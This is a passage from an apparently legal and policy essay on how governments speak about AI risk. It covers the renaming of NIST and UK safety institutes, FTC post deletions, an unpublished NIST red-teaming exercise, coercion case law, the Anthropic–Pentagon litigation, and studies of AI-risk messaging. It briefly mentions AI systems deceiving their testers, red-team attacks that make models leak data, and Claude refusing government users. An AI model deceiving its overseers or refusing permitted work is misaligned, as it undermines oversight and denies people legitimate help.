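Other critics have complained that the government was giving AI safety researchers special treatment. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, began setting up an AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that on 14 December a bipartisan group of House members, led by the Republican Frank Lucas and the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, wrote to NIST's director because they were concerned that the institute might fund outside organisations without enough openness about the research.

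According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff told congressional aides that the agency planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups without apparent competition or public notice. Lawmakers grew more worried when NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting in November or a briefing in December. A footnote in their letter cited a report on AI and biosecurity by RAND, a think tank, as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. The lawmakers also complained that AI safety findings were often self-referential, with researchers citing one another and seldom facing outside criticism.

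The complaint shows a failure of neutrality of treatment, because a team that doubted the dangers couldn't compete for a grant it didn't know about. It doesn't show that NIST picked the groups for their opinions, or that their research was wrong. The remedy is to advertise the money and have experts from several schools of thought judge the proposals. The 2026 rule would instead respond to favouritism by reducing the influence of peer review, which the lawmakers found missing in this case.

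### Taking "safety" out of names and documents

In March 2025 NIST sent new terms to the scientists and companies working with its AI Safety Institute. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a republished WIRED article, reports that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The new terms also no longer mentioned tools for labelling AI-generated content or tracing where content came from.

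Under the *AOSI* test, these changes define a programme, because NIST may decide what it wants help with and a member who still wants to study fairness can do so elsewhere. But the new wording isn't neutral. A chatbot can be ideologically biased, and it can also be unfair to job applicants of one race. Keeping "ideological bias" while dropping fairness favours the people who worry about the first problem. A later government that reversed the edit would be just as partial.

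In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Robertson reports in *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* that its new task included ensuring "US dominance" of AI standards. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that censorship and regulations had been used "under the guise of national security".

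A name is part of an official message, and people who feared AI had reason to read the new names as reassurance. But the names turned out to be a poor guide to the institutes' work. In May 2026 the US centre announced agreements to test companies' models before and after release, in what Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as a change of direction. The British institute, despite its new interest in security, wrote the letter about losing control of AI that Burnham read to Parliament. People worried about bias lost the most, since the British institute openly gave up that subject.

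Staff cuts can matter more than an agency's name. When reports of layoffs at NIST appeared in February 2025, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, told Fortune (2025) that they would deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needs to spot nuclear and biological dangers from AI. If an agency has no testers, the public is left with only the companies' own tests, even though the agency has not deleted any information or silenced anyone.

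In May 2026, NIST also renamed its consortium of outside partners from the AI Safety Consortium to the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST said the change reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption of AI (The National, 2026). It told existing members that they didn't need to reapply but had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. At the same time, it restarted a group on chemical and biological security, so the consortium resumed work on some of the most serious dangers after dropping "Safety" from its name.

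The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. None of these topics is about losing control of AI, so the cuts would again affect people concerned with present harms.

Guidance is the government's own speech, and officials may revise it, but changes to this guidance can have legal effects. A Texas law passed in 2025 gives companies a defence against some claims if they substantially comply with NIST's companion guide for generative AI, which covers chatbots and image generators. If NIST shortened that guide, a Texas company could do less and still have its defence. It seems reasonable to ask NIST to explain each cut and keep the earlier edition available.

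Governments can also influence what AI systems tell people. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if they meet two "unbiased AI" principles. The models must be truthful and ideologically neutral. Truthfulness includes admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Neutrality means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order singles out DEI as an ideology to keep out.

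A buyer may specify what it wants, and a company can sell a different model to everyone else. But if training two versions costs too much, the government's terms will also decide what the public hears. Those terms would do little harm on AI risk if officials applied them literally. A chatbot asked whether AI could escape control would have to give the range of expert opinion and admit the uncertainty, which would be better than most official messages. However, an official might classify the pessimistic or optimistic end of that range as ideology.

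### The Federal Trade Commission's missing posts

In March 2025, soon after Andrew Ferguson became its chair, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) removed more than 300 posts from its website. Fast Feed's *FTC Removes Posts Critical of Amazon, Microsoft, and AI Companies*, a summary of WIRED's reporting, notes that the posts spanned four years and included advice on AI and on privacy cases against Amazon and Microsoft. The court records of those cases stayed public, but the FTC removed its plain explanation of what other companies should learn from them.

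Several posts about AI stayed online until later in the year, but Gizmodo reports that at least three were gone by October. All three were written by the staff of Ferguson's predecessor, Lina Khan. One summarised concerns about AI that consumers had reported to the agency. Another, "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", described dangers such as fraud and illegal discrimination. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* reports that the agency gave no explanation.

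The third post supported open-weights models, which are AI systems whose inner settings anyone can download and study. The White House supports them too, and had said so in its AI Action Plan only weeks before the post disappeared. So the FTC may have been removing Khan's work regardless of its content. That would still be partisan, but it wouldn't show that the agency set out to hide the dangers of AI.

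It is unclear whether the removals were legal. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to preserve their records, but an agency can take a page off its website and keep the file. The Open Government Data Act promotes public access to official data, but a blog post may not count as data. Doctors succeeded with a different argument after health agencies took down web pages in response to Trump's order on "gender ideology". In July 2025 a federal judge, John Bates, ruled that the agencies had acted unlawfully, partly because they hadn't properly considered the people who relied on the pages. A small business that had used the FTC's advice on AI could make a similar case, though it would be harder to win than one about medical information.

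The FTC had an easier way to disown old advice than deleting it. A source told WIRED that the agency's leaders under Biden put warning labels on guidance they disagreed with from earlier administrations, because they feared that removing it would break the law. Readers could still see the old guidance and know that the agency no longer endorsed it.

### Labelling, deleting and withholding

Suppose an agency published a post warning that AI systems sometimes deceive the people testing them, and its new leaders think the warning is exaggerated. They could act on that opinion in several ways. Leaders worried about AI risk would have the same options if they inherited a reassuring post.

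| Act | Effect on private speakers | What the public loses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a new message | None; anyone can dispute it | Nothing, if the old post stays up |
| Label the old post as out of date | None | Nothing, if the label is accurate |
| Delete the old post | No direct effect, but critics can no longer link to an official source | The post, unless someone has kept a copy |
| Withhold the test results behind it | None, unless a contract also silences the testers | Evidence that may exist nowhere else |

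Officials can abuse labels. "Superseded in 2026; see the new assessment" is informative, while "discredited alarmism" is an insult with no reasons given. Deletion is sometimes right, for instance when a page contains someone's medical history or instructions for making a weapon. Even then, the agency can leave a note of what it removed and why.

Deleting a post often does little to suppress its contents, but it removes the agency's authority from the advice and makes it harder to find. The Internet Archive, a private library of web pages, kept copies of the FTC's posts, and the removals drew news coverage to warnings that few people had been reading. But a shopkeeper looking for advice on the FTC's website won't know that the copies exist.

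Outside archives cannot preserve a document that an agency never released. In October 2024, NIST helped run an exercise in which researchers attacked several AI systems and found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by leaking personal data or producing misinformation. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published the results. Unnamed sources told WIRED that the report was one of several AI documents NIST held back for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. If the sources were right, officials suppressed evidence before anyone in the new government had asked them to.

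The researchers who took part could still talk about what they had done, so the loss fell mainly on companies and citizens who never saw the full results. A confidentiality clause would have made it worse, because an agency that hires outside experts to test an AI system and forbids them to discuss it both deprives the public of evidence and restricts private speakers. Some secrecy is justified while a company repairs a dangerous flaw, and a fixed end date would prevent the repair from becoming a permanent excuse. A public list of unpublished tests, with the reason each was withheld, would at least let people know what to ask for.

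## When official criticism becomes pressure or punishment

Officials who dislike what someone says about AI can complain to the speaker's publisher, employer or customers, even if they control no grant or website. American law allows harsh criticism but not threats, and the two can be hard to tell apart because officials rarely state a threat outright.

### Advice that booksellers dared not ignore

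In the 1950s Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which had no power to ban a book or fine anyone. It sent distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for readers under 18, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. It also sent the lists to the police, and an officer usually called to ask what the distributor had done about them. Max Silverstein, a wholesaler, received at least 35 of these notices. He stopped selling the listed titles, including the bestselling novel *Peyton Place*, and returned unsold copies to the publishers.

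Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for them. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which distributors were free to reject. Justice William Brennan answered that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them. He judged the notices by how they worked in practice. The publishers could sue even though the commission had written only to their distributors, because the pressure on Silverstein kept their books off the shelves. Brennan still allowed officials to talk informally with distributors about how to comply with a valid law.

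*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned the same tactic in the insurance business. After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York, published letters urging firms to consider whether dealing with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA) could harm their reputations. The NRA alleged that she also met executives of the insurer Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

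All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor endorsed four questions as a guide, none of them decisive:

1. What words and tone did the official use?
2. Did the official have power over the recipient?
3. Did the recipient take the message as a threat?
4. Did the message mention bad consequences for refusing?

Some of the insurance that the NRA promoted did break New York law, and Vullo could have pursued those violations. But she could not lawfully try to weaken the NRA's advocacy by offering leniency to companies that stopped doing business with the group. The NRA has gained little from this limit on officials so far, because in 2025 an appeal court held that Vullo was immune from its claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

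Suppose an official calls an AI company's latest risk estimate hysterical or complacent, and next week the same official will decide whether the company may export its models. The official's power alone makes the remark hard to ignore, and mentioning the export licence would probably turn it into a threat.

### What *Murthy* left open

The Supreme Court did not decide where criticism becomes coercion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the case about the Biden administration's messages to social media companies, because it ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. They wanted an injunction, so they had to show that a particular official had probably caused a platform to restrict a particular plaintiff's posts, and that this was likely to happen again. Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out that the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts about Covid-19 and had begun doing so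 before many of the messages. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that one plaintiff, a health activist named Jill Hines, had shown enough, and he called the pressure on Facebook subtler than Vullo's but "no less coercive".

The majority therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The appeal court had thought that strong official encouragement can be unlawful even without a threat, and the majority left that question open too. The rule on standing makes hidden pressure even harder to challenge, because a company that already has a policy on "AI misinformation" can say it would have removed a researcher's forecast anyway.

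The case ended in March 2026 with a settlement that left the question unanswered. The Trump administration accepted a court-enforced agreement that for ten years bars three federal health and cybersecurity offices from threatening social media companies to get the plaintiffs' lawful posts removed. A settlement binds only its parties and sets no precedent, so an AI researcher can't rely on this one.

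In all three cases, officials pressured an intermediary. An official can also retaliate against the speaker directly, and in 2026 two federal courts disagreed about whether the US government had retaliated against Anthropic.

### A contract dispute about surveillance and weapons

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes a relationship that went well at first. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for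 mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks and attacks targets by itself.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be used in combat without human control. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

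The Pentagon replied that the restrictions were unnecessary because legislation or military policy already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. The Pentagon also objected to giving any supplier a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably worry about having to make that call during a battle.

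Both sides also argued in public. On 9 January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add an "any lawful use" clause to all its AI contracts, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He also said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The same month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times.

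Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree, though he accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

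### Two posts and two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social media site and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave departments that depended on Claude six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the phase-out, so this threat was not a demand for silence. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

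On 3 March Hegseth made the formal designation, using two different laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, and it sued in both on 9 March. (CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.)

| Measure | What it ordered | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products | Judge Lin: unlawful retaliation |
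| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic | Judge Lin: unlawful retaliation |
| Designation under a defence procurement law, 3 March | Anthropic excluded from contracts for national security systems | Judge Lin: unlawful retaliation |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law, 3 March | Claude excluded from the department's supply chain, including work by subcontractors | D.C. Circuit: lawful |

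### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin suspended the first three measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She explained in the ruling that, to prove retaliation, a speaker must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the official response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the speaker shows all three, the government loses unless it proves that it would have done the same thing anyway, not merely that it could have.

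The government argued that negotiating a contract isn't protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on government use of AI, and speech on a subject of such public importance stays protected in contract talks. She cited *Vullo*, where the Court had refused to treat an attack on a group's business relationships as unrelated to speech.

The government didn't dispute that its measures could chill speech. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had told the company of their fears and doubts about being associated with it. Trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment. In another brief, 38 people who work at major AI companies said the measures threatened "professional debate" among those best placed to recognise catastrophic misuse of AI. These statements came from Anthropic and its supporters, and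 they describe fear but don't show how many people kept quiet. They are enough for a legal test based on how an ordinary person would react, but finding out how many researchers actually censor themselves would require surveys.

To judge motive, Lin relied partly on timing, since the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal, and partly on the officials' own words. Both posts attacked Anthropic's ideology and accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin took "strong-arm" to mean public pressure, because the private emails had stayed respectful. The officials had announced the penalty on social media before starting the formal process that was supposed to establish the risk.

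A four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, gave the government's whole rationale. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when the company asserted an "approval role" in operations. Anthropic then behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", Michael wrote, and finally questioned the use of its technology during a military operation. Only one of these four steps is about the press, so Lin's conclusion that the risk finding rested principally on the company's public conduct seems too strong. But a security assessment has no obvious need to mention a supplier's press coverage, and the government could hardly deny that criticism played a part when its own memorandum listed it.

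The government's technical case was even weaker. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during combat or hide "backdoors" in it. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. Instead, the government argued that a future model might arrive with hidden flaws, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Officials also kept dealing with the company. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, and in April the White House discussed working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

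The government's best reply was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the measures came only after it refused the clause. Lin answered that Anthropic's restrictions were just as old, and that officials had praised Claude throughout. She also read a government filing as conceding that signing would not have spared Anthropic the measures. In that filing, the government said the department would still worry that the company might secretly alter a model, whatever the contract allowed. Her reading is hard to reconcile with the meeting on 24 February, at which Hegseth offered to spare Anthropic the measures if it signed.

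Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs. Lin refused that latitude because banning a company from every agency and telling other firms to shun it goes far beyond ending a contract. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient standard. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier, and her March injunction had expressly left it free to stop using Claude and move to a competitor by lawful means.

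Days after Lin's order, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. Lin had no jurisdiction over the designation under the 2018 law.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could review that designation. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

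On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency exclude a supplier if this is necessary to protect national security and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Act defines supply chain risk as the possibility that "any person" may "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use.

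Anthropic said words such as "manipulate" and "deny" describe spies and saboteurs. The majority thought that to "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and that to "deny" a use can mean to refuse it. It therefore read the law as concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as CCIA quotes the opinion. The wording gave Katsas some support, because the 2018 law refers to "any person", whereas the defence procurement law in Lin's case refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system.

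The majority also viewed the facts differently from Lin. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had more than once refused requests from government users. More recently, a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform when needed. Lin had given similar evidence little weight. She noted that when staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention met refusals in 2025, they were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a question about the overseas operation, and Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the military's judgement of the danger. At the hearing in May, Katsas had said that Claude "might not work in ways the government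 wants it to work", and Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On free speech, the majority used nearly the same three-part test as Lin. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion materially harmed the company. But in a passage reprinted in the magazine Reason, it found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. The department had awarded Anthropic the $200 million agreement while the company was openly campaigning for limits on AI. It had kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, and acted "only when the negotiations broke down". In Katsas's view, "the nub of this dispute was contractual". He thought the rhetoric in Hegseth's post was a poor basis for judging whether an official act was lawful, and he pointed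 out that even the post was mostly about the refused clause.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had received no fair hearing. The 2018 law lets an agency act first and give notice afterwards in urgent cases, and the judges found that the department had promptly explained its decision and let the company contest it. Lin had found no urgency that justified acting first under the other law.

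Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, which she thought Congress had aimed at "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department finds too restrictive. This is a serious objection, because Anthropic had deceived no one. It had put its two restrictions in writing and openly refused to remove them. Because Henderson believed the law didn't authorise the exclusion, she didn't need to decide whether it was also retaliation, so only two of the three judges ruled on the free-speech question.

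On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Defence Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

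### Penalising a view or declining to buy

The two rulings conflict only in part. Lin ruled on a government-wide ban and a boycott by private firms, while the D.C. Circuit ruled on an exclusion from one department's supply chain. Someone could consistently think that the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems but may not forbid an aircraft manufacturer to use Claude for non-military work. The courts do disagree about why Hegseth acted on 3 March, and that disagreement would matter in any later dispute between a government and a supplier with strong opinions about AI.

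Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused a contract term and criticised the department, so timing can't show which of the two caused what followed. To separate the causes, a court would want to compare Anthropic with a supplier that publicly criticised the department but accepted the term, and with another that refused the term but never spoke to the press.

On the first comparison, Amodei's January essay brought no penalty while a deal still seemed possible, which is some evidence for the D.C. Circuit's view. There is almost no evidence on the second. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so nobody knows how he would have treated one that declined politely and in private. With so little evidence, the burden of proof becomes very important. Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have treated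 a company that refused silently just as harshly, and it couldn't. The D.C. Circuit's test instead required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

Lin's allocation seems fairer where officials have cited the criticism, because they know their own reasons and can produce the records. It would be less fair if any supplier that lost a contract could bring a free-speech case just by having issued a critical press release the day before. Her requirement that the speaker first prove that the criticism was a substantial motive gives some protection against that.

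The size of the response is often easier to judge than the motive. When a customer declines to buy, the seller loses that sale. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. That estimate comes from a party to the lawsuit, and the injunction prevented most of the loss. Even so, losing the contract can't by itself explain an estimated loss at least twenty times as large. *D.C. Circuit Review*, on the law blog Notice & Comment, observes that the department did not simply wind down the relationship.

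A real security risk could explain part of the excess. If Claude might fail in combat, it might also fail when a subcontractor builds it into a targeting system, so excluding only direct purchases would not remove the risk. That risk doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator also dropped Claude, or why there was a rule against unrelated business between private firms. That rule worked much as Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's did, by making other companies afraid to deal with the target.

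Contradictions in the government's conduct are weaker evidence than Lin suggested. She doubted that Hegseth could regard Anthropic as a danger while considering whether to compel its services as essential, but a general may fear a supplier precisely because the army depends on it. Michael's "very close" email is harder to explain this way, since few people would expect an agreed clause to make a saboteur trustworthy overnight.

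A refusal to sell on certain terms can also express a view. Anthropic's two restrictions, for example, were based on its opinion of what AI can safely do. If the law treated every such refusal as protected speech, a government could never insist on a term that a supplier opposed on principle. But without any protection for refusals, officials could write their side of an AI dispute into a contract and ruin anyone who declined to sign. The Supreme Court's distinction for grants, between defining a programme and using money to control speech outside it, suggests a reasonable compromise. Under that approach, the department could make the "all lawful uses" clause a condition of buying Claude, because the clause required Anthropic to permit certain uses, not to profess a belief. The department could not use the refusal as a reason to interfere with the company's other business.

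The same reasoning would apply to a government that feared AI. Suppose it required every supplier to install a switch that let inspectors shut down the supplier's models, and one company refused, telling newspapers that the danger of losing control was a fantasy. The government could buy from someone else. It could exclude the company's models from power stations if it had evidence that a model without a switch was dangerous there. But suppose the government also barred the company from selling to schools, told banks to close the company's accounts, and cited its "hostile" interviews in the official reasons. A court should then ask whether the government would have done the same to a company that had refused quietly.

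## How official messages affect belief, trust and dissent

Judge Lin applied a legal standard to decide whether the government's measures against Anthropic would silence an ordinary speaker. Researchers can measure how people respond to milder acts, such as a warning or a slogan. Official advocacy is easier to defend if such messages rarely change minds. The case for balance is stronger if one-sided messages reduce trust in government, and the case against all official promotion is stronger if people who disagree stop speaking up.

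### Whether messages about AI change minds

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction. Depending on the group, the headlines described AI as a threat to humanity's existence, described its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or praised its benefits. A control group read nothing.

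Reading a few headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

The experiments also tested Loi and colleagues' complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones, and reading about extinction didn't consistently reduce that worry. In one experiment, it lowered their rating of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but the next experiment did not repeat the result. This is good evidence that a warning about extinction doesn't make citizens indifferent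 to present harms such as biased hiring software, but it can't show whether such a warning diverts money or regulators' time.

Longer texts may have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about AI catastrophe. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, and the data fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, while the results on losing control of AI were inconclusive. The study compared answers before and after reading, without a control group. It also asked different questions about safety testing each time, which may explain part of the drop in confidence.

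In the main part of the study, 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some versions described systems in human terms, such as "how they think", and others described mechanisms. The wording made little or no immediate difference. This is modest evidence that a change of vocabulary like the White House's renaming order would have little effect, although the study was not about names for AI.

The largest shift came from a live event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development went unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who knew less about the subject tended to change their estimates more. But the attendees had chosen to come and were already far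 more worried than most AI researchers in Grace's survey, so the result is weak evidence of how a leaflet sent to every household would affect opinion.

Messages can also change which policies people support. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic, less keen on regulation and more willing to subsidise AI adoption.

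*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* reports an experiment with 993 people, some of whom were told that unrestricted AI tools could erode quantitative reasoning. Their beliefs ended up 0.43 standard deviations from the control group's, a moderate difference. On average, they thought the tools did harm in the long run, while the control group thought the tools helped. Their demand for the tools hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions rose. A government that campaigns for or against AI rules may therefore help create the public support that it later cites as its mandate.

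In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four warnings about AI and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. The method only ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked may still persuade people.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and suggest using everyday concerns to build demand for measures against AI risk in general. Campaigners are free to do this, but a government would be hiding its reasons from the voters who have to judge them if it feared losing control of AI but talked only about children and chatbots, or if it wanted AI for its army but talked only about curing cancer.

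### Whether it matters that a government is speaking

Unlike these studies, an experiment from April 2026 compared a government's message with the same message from other sources. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Meijuan Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about an AI risk. The post appeared to come from a government, scientists, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI.

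The published dataset includes the design and the raw answers but no findings. With roughly 106 people for each source, it could show whether readers find a government's warning more credible than a company's. It includes measures of trust in AI and in science but not in the government, and Chinese answers about official sources may not apply in countries where people can more safely say they disbelieve officials. The best evidence on how official messages affect trust comes from other topics.

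### Admitting doubt

Officials often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

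| Way of stating uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 standard deviations | −0.03, no clear effect |
| Words alone | −0.55 standard deviations | −0.21 standard deviations |

The results held for immigration figures, on which British opinion is divided, and people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they responded to the uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues then ran a trial on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw different versions of a real article. Those who read that unemployment was 3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less.

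Van der Bles and colleagues studied facts that someone could in principle check, and their ranges were mostly narrow. An agency that reports how often AI systems broke their instructions in tests faces the same kind of uncertainty, so it can probably publish a range with little loss of trust. The finding may not extend to forecasts of catastrophe. The huge gap between the sceptics and the worried specialists in Rosenberg's study is a disagreement between people rather than a margin of error, and we can't assume that readers would take it as calmly as a range around an unemployment figure.

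The AI Security Institute told Burnham that it was "highly uncertain". This expressed uncertainty only in words, the form that reduced trust the most. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later study with similar results, advises against replacing a known range with a vague statement of uncertainty. That advice doesn't help when nobody has a defensible range, and inventing one would have been worse than what the institute did.

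Governments may also face more suspicion than statisticians. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews work by Johnson and Slovic on presenting environmental health risks as ranges. In one study, about a third of participants thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent, and about 40 per cent did not think the government was telling the truth. In a later analysis of this research, more participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence (25 to 49 per cent) than as a sign of the opposite (8 to 20 per cent).

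### Reassurance, persuasion and manufactured doubt

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested open and vaguely reassuring messages on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen adds that people who hesitate because of openness have reasons for hesitating, which officials can still answer.

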